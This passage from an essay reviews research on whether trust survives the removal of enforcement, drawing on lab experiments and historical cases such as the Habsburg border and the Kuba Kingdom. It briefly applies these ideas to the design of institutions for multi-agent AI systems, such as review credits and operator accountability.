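Törnberg draws on Ostrom's work to propose that agents should have to contribute to use a shared resource. For example, AI agents can write scientific papers much faster than anyone can check them, so a journal could require whoever operates an agent to earn credits by reviewing other papers. If each submission needs three reviews, an operator who submits ten papers has to supply 30. Operators might meet this requirement with careless reviews or by approving each other's work, so Törnberg suggests that the reviews also need reviewing.

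Törnberg runs an experimental journal for AI agents, *MoltJournal*, with rules of this kind, but reports no results from it. The next step would be to place similar groups of agents under different rules and compare them. This is much easier with AI agents than with villages, because researchers can run the same models many times and change only one rule, such as whether sanctions are graduated. Ostrom could not isolate a single rule this way in her historical comparisons.

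*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* calls shared tools, limited resources and the authority to make decisions "artificial commons". It argues that researchers should test a model together with the institution it works in, because agents that behave well individually can still produce harmful results as a group. It also suggests varying the mix of agents and the ways a group can repair cooperation after it breaks down.

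### Where the comparison fails

The historical communities could threaten people with losses that were hard to avoid, because a Maghribi trader could not easily find another network and a rancher could not easily move. But losing access to a market may not matter to an AI agent, and its operator may be able to replace the agent at once.

In the private judge model's example, a merchant with a bad record lost future trade worth 32, so the judge could demand damages of up to 32. If an operator can register a new agent for 3 and trade as before, a bad record costs only 3, and the operator will refuse to pay damages above that. Deterring fraud takes damages of at least 20, so the system will fail even if the judge's records are complete and accurate.

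One answer is to hold responsible someone who can't be replaced so easily. Törnberg argues that accountability should rest with an identifiable person or organisation, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it used. A market could then apply a judgment to every agent the operator runs, much as the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza. This would give operators a strong reason to control their agents, but could also shut out agents that had done nothing wrong.

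Maghribi agents also differed from most AI agents in having wealth of their own. In Greif's data, 71% of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly were both merchants and agents, compared with 21% of such traders in twelfth-century Genoa. A Maghribi agent therefore often had goods or money with other traders, who could withhold it if he was accused. An AI agent usually owns nothing, so its operator would have to leave a deposit to create a similar risk.

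AI agents have some advantages. An agent can search a register in seconds, while a medieval merchant might have waited weeks for a letter about a stranger. In the private judge example, free record checks would raise the value of a clean record from 32 to 40. This would allow slightly larger judgments, but only if neither the agent nor its operator could escape the record.

A small first fine may also work differently on an AI agent than on a farmer, who remembers paying it and knows that the next will be larger. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks can't learn from a warning, so the warning has to reach an operator who is willing and able to change how the agent behaves.

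## Whether good institutions leave lasting trust behind

The merchants and farmers in the historical cases kept their sanctions for as long as they kept cooperating, so we can't tell whether their trust would have outlived the sanctions. A community could eventually relax enforcement if years of fair enforcement had taught people to trust each other, but relaxing it would bring back the original problem if people were only relying on the penalties.

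### Two theories of what people learn

The political scientists Rothstein and Stolle argue in *The Quality of Government and Social Capital* that trust between citizens depends heavily on institutions, and that it grows best where "street-level" officials, such as police officers and clerks, are effective, impartial and fair. Other scholars had credited clubs and voluntary associations with building this trust.

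Holmberg and Rothstein (2020) argue in *Social Trust* that people judge others by how they see officials behave. Someone who has to bribe a clerk for a permit may reason that if even officials cheat, ordinary people surely do. They propose this to explain why some groups of Swedes, such as supporters of the populist Sweden Democrats, trust other people less. But the causation could also run the other way, because distrustful people may be quicker to suspect officials of corruption.

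Yamagishi took nearly the opposite view, that people who can rely on assurance have little need to judge strangers, so they get little practice at it and stay wary. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* reports a survey of 501 Americans and 1,136 Japanese. The Americans said they trusted people in general more and cared more about reputation, while the Japanese saw more benefit in dealing with others through personal relations. This fits the theory if Japanese life offers more assurance, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and people may interpret survey questions differently.

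Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe, in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, tested part of the theory in two experiments. When players were unsure whether others would exploit them, they tended to commit to particular partners, especially if they had low general trust. Commitment makes dealings safer, but someone who always deals with the same partner learns nothing about anybody else. Similarly, the World Economic Forum's *This is how trust changes across cultures* (2018) describes Japanese participants as more willing than British ones to make costly commitments that reduced their financial risk.

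The two theories concern different evidence, so they conflict less than they appear to. Penalties can make it hard to tell whether ordinary people are trustworthy, but a clerk who refuses a bribe they could safely take gives people a reason to trust.

Cook, Hardin and Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that both theories overstate the importance of trust. People usually know too little about strangers or officials to have good reason to trust them, and much cooperation relies instead on laws, professional rules and other arrangements. For example, a bank customer doesn't need to judge the cashier's character. If they are right, a society can do well with little trust between strangers, but it can't expect to stop needing its institutions.

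### Cooperation that carries over

Several experiments have tested whether people who get used to cooperating under one set of rules continue to cooperate where those rules don't apply. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people at a Harvard laboratory play the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners for less than 20 minutes. The chance that each round would be followed by another with the same partner was 7/8 in some sessions and 1/8 in the others.

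In the long games, a player who defected against a cooperative partner gained 1 point. If the partner then stopped cooperating, the defector lost 3 points in each later round, and there were seven later rounds on average. In the short games, a defector gained 2 points and could expect to lose only about 0.4. People mostly learned to cooperate in the long games and to defect in the short ones.

Everyone then played several one-off games without knowing how their new partners had behaved. In one game, players could give money to somebody who had no say. In the trust game, the trustor could send 50 units, which the experimenter tripled to 150.

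| Behaviour afterwards | After short games | After long games |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money given away | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Share of the 150 units that trustees returned | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Units that trustors expected back | 33 | 48 |

The players' expectations were accurate. Trustees returned about 33 units on average after the short games and 51 after the long ones, so trustors who sent their money lost some of it on average after the short games and roughly broke even after the long ones. More trustors sent their money after the long games, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who had played the long games were also more likely to agree that most people can be trusted.

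The partners in the long games had assurance, as defined here, because each could retaliate. That assurance still seems to have left behind some trust and a good deal of trustworthiness. Peysakhovich and Rand attribute this to habit. The effect was strong among people who gave at least one wrong answer on a test with tempting but incorrect answers, and nearly absent among the 31 who got everything right. People who stop to think may notice that the old incentives no longer apply.

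The main weakness is that everybody played either long or short games first. Without a group that had played neither, the experiment can't show whether the long games raised trust or the short ones lowered it. Peysakhovich and Rand also measured the effects immediately afterwards and did not vary how long people played.

In two experiments, cooperation fell sharply once the rules stopped supporting it, although people began the new phase more cooperatively than they ended it. By contrast, an experiment by Bohnet and Huck gave some evidence that playing with strangers under a reputation system lowered later trust, as Yamagishi's theory would predict.

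Even a brief carry-over could matter when the best choice is to do what others do. A little goodwill at the start can then lead a group to settle on cooperation, which sustains itself. In a public goods game, the goodwill would probably fade.

### Carry-over from fines

Retaliation by a partner differs from a fine imposed by an authority, which might make people feel controlled, so Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand tested fines in *From good institutions to good norms*. They had 516 Americans play ten rounds of an online public goods game in groups of three, with each player given 140 points per round. In some groups, an authority inspected each player with a probability of 5–20% and fined them 1.5 points for every point they had kept.

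These fines failed the deterrence condition because keeping a point gained a player 0.5 or 0.6 points, depending on the version, while the expected fine was at most 0.3. Even so, contributions averaged 83% of the maximum with inspections and 46% without. A 5% chance of inspection worked as well as a 20% chance. Players may have worried about the size of the fine, since someone who kept everything and was inspected would lose 210 points.

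Afterwards, players could share money with a stranger from outside their group. Those who had played with inspections gave 32.4% of it, compared with 25.3% for those who had played without. The difference was larger (36.8% against 25.2%) when people made this decision immediately after the public goods game. When they first played a short game about punishing a selfish stranger, the difference was smaller (28.1% against 25.5%) and could easily be due to chance.

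The fines therefore don't seem to have made people less generous, but their benefit may not have lasted through one intervening task. The statistical test for a difference between the two orders was inconclusive, and the experiment measured generosity rather than trust.

Stagnaro and colleagues also surveyed 2,412 Americans about their confidence in the police and courts. People with more confidence gave slightly more to strangers, but confidence explained less than 1% of the differences in giving. Something else, such as a generally positive view of others, could explain both the confidence and the giving, since nobody assigned these people to good or bad courts.

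Cassar, d'Adda and Grosjean (2013), in *Institutional Quality, Culture, and Norms of Cooperation*, measured trust more directly. They had 346 people in Italy and Kosovo play a trust game without enforcement before and after a market game with randomly assigned institutions. Trust and trustworthiness both rose significantly after people experienced better institutions. But every version of the market game had some institution, so the experiment compares worse enforcement with better enforcement and does not show what happens to trust after people have had none.

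### Enforcing one rule and not another

People often have some duties that are enforced and others that aren't, and they rarely move from a fully enforced world to an unenforced one. A university department, for example, can check that its members teach their classes, but not that they help their colleagues.

Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, recreated this situation with 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich. Groups of four played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds, with 20 points for each game. In some groups, an authority watched one game and took all of a player's income from that game if the player contributed less than a set minimum. The other game had no enforcement.

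In one version, the minimum was always 20. In another, each member proposed a minimum every round and the lowest proposal applied, so no one faced a higher minimum than they had proposed. The minimum in these groups averaged 7 at the start and nearly 18 in the last five rounds. The table shows average contributions in the game without enforcement.

| Contributions to the unenforced game | No rule in either game | Minimum of 20 in the other game | Minimum chosen by the group in the other game |
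|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 11.5 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Last round | 4.3 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| All rounds | 9.2 | 12.5 | 12.3 |

The fixed minimum raised contributions by 11.1 points in the game it covered and by 3.4 points in the unenforced game, or 30% as much. With the chosen minimum, the increase in the unenforced game was 38% as large as in the covered one. The increase came from people who were already contributing something, and complete free riders did not start to contribute. A well-enforced rule in one game therefore slowed the usual decline in contributions to the other but did not stop it.

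After the 20 rounds, players made a one-off contribution with no rule in force, first with their own group and then with strangers. Those who had experienced enforcement expected more from others in both cases. They also contributed more, although the difference was not statistically significant when players from the fixed-minimum groups played with strangers.

Engl and colleagues had also asked the same questions before the 20 rounds, so their results show how expectations changed. In groups without a rule, people expected less of others at the end than at the start. In groups with the fixed minimum, expectations hardly changed. In groups that chose their own minimum, people came to expect more of each other, but no more of strangers than before. Enforcement therefore seems mainly to have preserved the trust people brought with them, which 20 rounds without enforcement would have eroded.

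Part of this effect was probably indirect, since players also saw each other contribute to the unenforced game and may have gained some of their confidence from that. This could help explain why trust fell in the experiments by Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, whose participants had a sanction removed without ever learning how the others behaved. If so, enforcement is less likely to undermine trust when people can also see each other behave well voluntarily. This can't be the whole explanation, because trust was also low after sanctions in one experiment by Chen, Pillutla and Yao where people did see what others gave.

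The carry-over was also less reliable than the first results suggested. In a follow-up, groups decided by majority vote whether to require a minimum contribution of 20, and nearly always chose to. The rule worked as well as before in the game it covered, but contributions to the other game rose by only 0.7 points, which could be chance. Engl and colleagues could not explain the weaker carry-over.

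How long cooperation outlasts enforcement may also depend on the kind of incentive. *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) reports that contributions in public goods games stayed above their usual level for a time after either rewards or penalties ended, but the effect of rewards persisted much more strongly. Monetary penalties produced the highest contributions while they were in place. A group that plans to stop enforcing a norm may therefore want a different incentive from one that plans to enforce it forever.

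### Old borders

Laboratory sessions last a few hours at most. To study longer periods, economists have looked for places where neighbouring communities once lived under different institutions.

The Habsburg Empire, which collapsed after the First World War, had a reputation for fairly honest and hard-working officials. Its old border now runs through Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro. Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, in *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!*, compared people on either side of it within the same modern country, using a survey from 2006. Becker and Woessmann (2013), in *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions*, summarise the results for people living within 200 km of each other across the border:

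- People on the formerly Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more, and were less likely to pay bribes to them.
- They did not trust the president or parliament significantly more.
- They did not trust other people more, and were no more likely to belong to civic organisations.

The differences disappeared when the researchers pretended the border had been 100 km further in or out, so a gradual change from west to east does not explain them well. The two sides also had similar medieval towns and trade routes, although they could have differed in other ways before the Habsburgs arrived.

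A more serious problem is that the courts may still be better on the Habsburg side. If people there pay fewer bribes today, their greater trust may simply be accurate. Honest administration would then have survived the empire, passed from one generation of officials to the next, and trust would not have outlived the institution that supports it. Becker and Woessmann list the quality of officials as one of several possible channels and leave the question open.

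Walker (2018), in *Historical Legacies in Savings*, found that people's savings still differed between the two sides of an old imperial border in Romania. The difference was linked to their access to financial services today, and Walker found no evidence that it reflected inherited attitudes to saving.

The Habsburg results support only part of Rothstein and Stolle's theory, because the effect appeared in dealings with local officials but did not extend to trust in other people. Karaja and Rubin (2022), in *The cultural transmission of trust norms*, found more support for the theory in a much smaller area. They ran trust games in Romanian villages only seven kilometres apart, which had been on opposite sides of the Austrian border from 1775 to 1919. Villagers on the Austrian side were more likely to trust outsiders if their families had roots in the village. This suggests that families can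 pass trust on for generations. But the border also influenced who moved to the area in the late eighteenth century, so the settlers may have brought this trust with them rather than developed it under Austrian rule.

### A strong state and weaker rule-following

The Kuba Kingdom, founded in Central Africa in the early seventeenth century, had courts with juries, a police force, taxes and an unwritten constitution. Its neighbours lived in independent villages and chieftaincies with less developed institutions. *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) found that people from the kingdom followed rules less and cheated more for material gain than people from just outside it.

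The Cato Institute's *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, a brief based on this research, suggests that the state crowded out people's own norms of rule-following. Parents may have had less reason to teach their children honesty if the police and courts would make them follow the rules anyway. This resembles Yamagishi's argument but is more worrying, because it concerns whether people are trustworthy, not just whether they can recognise trustworthiness in others.

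The kingdom's borders were not random, and its people may have differed from their neighbours before it existed or had different experiences since. A well-organised state can also be harsh. If people obeyed the Kuba state without thinking it fair, we can learn little from its legacy about the impartial officials that Rothstein and Stolle have in mind.

In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) had 2,568 young people in 23 countries roll a die twice in private and report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, and a 6 earned nothing. Honest reports would average 2.5 units, and people who always lied as much as possible would get 5. Someone who reported the higher-paying of the two rolls would average about 3.5 and might feel they were only bending the rule.

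People claimed more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, but few lied as much as they could have. The country figures dated from 2003, when most participants were still children, so they had not caused these violations. Growing up among unpunished violations may therefore make people less honest. But this is a correlation between countries, and an older difference in culture or wealth could have caused both the corruption and the dishonesty.

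The Kuba and 23-country results conflict only if a strong state and a low rate of violations are the same thing. A state can have many police officers and still be corrupt. Together with the Habsburg findings, these results suggest that the honesty of institutions matters more than their strength, although no study here varied the two separately.

### Withdrawing enforcement once trust exists

None of the historical studies covered people living without enforcement. The Habsburg Empire disappeared, but courts and police remained on both sides of its former border. In the experiments, researchers did not track participants after the session. The evidence therefore gives little support to the hope that a community can enforce a norm for some years and then stop.

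The carry-over experiments suggest that most households would keep paying for a while if the garden association stopped checking who had paid, but would probably stop once they noticed that others had. The association could slow the decline by telling members that it was ending the checks because it trusted them, as Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues did with their participants.

If the association stops checking dues, it might also lose cooperation that it never checked. In the experiment with two games, the fixed minimum raised contributions by 14.5 points in total, and almost a quarter of this increase came from the game without enforcement. An authority that looks only at the activity it regulates would miss that part. If carry-over also works in reverse, ending the checks could make neighbours less willing to do things like clear snow from a shared path.

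Waiting longer before withdrawing enforcement helps only if trust grows in the meantime. Trust may grow if people see fair officials and some voluntary cooperation every day. In a community like the one Yamagishi describes, where people rely on penalties and never test each other, they would learn nothing new from ten more years of enforcement. If the Kuba result reflects crowding out, waiting could make things worse, because a new generation would grow up with less practice at following rules voluntarily.

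A safer approach is to first test trust by stopping enforcement where little is at stake. By Coleman's rule, people need less confidence in each other when they have less to lose, so a resident might sensibly lend neighbours garden tools without a deposit before relying on them for a large shared bill. Each returned tool is then evidence that the neighbours are trustworthy. If the tools don't come back, the association has lost little and still has its lock.
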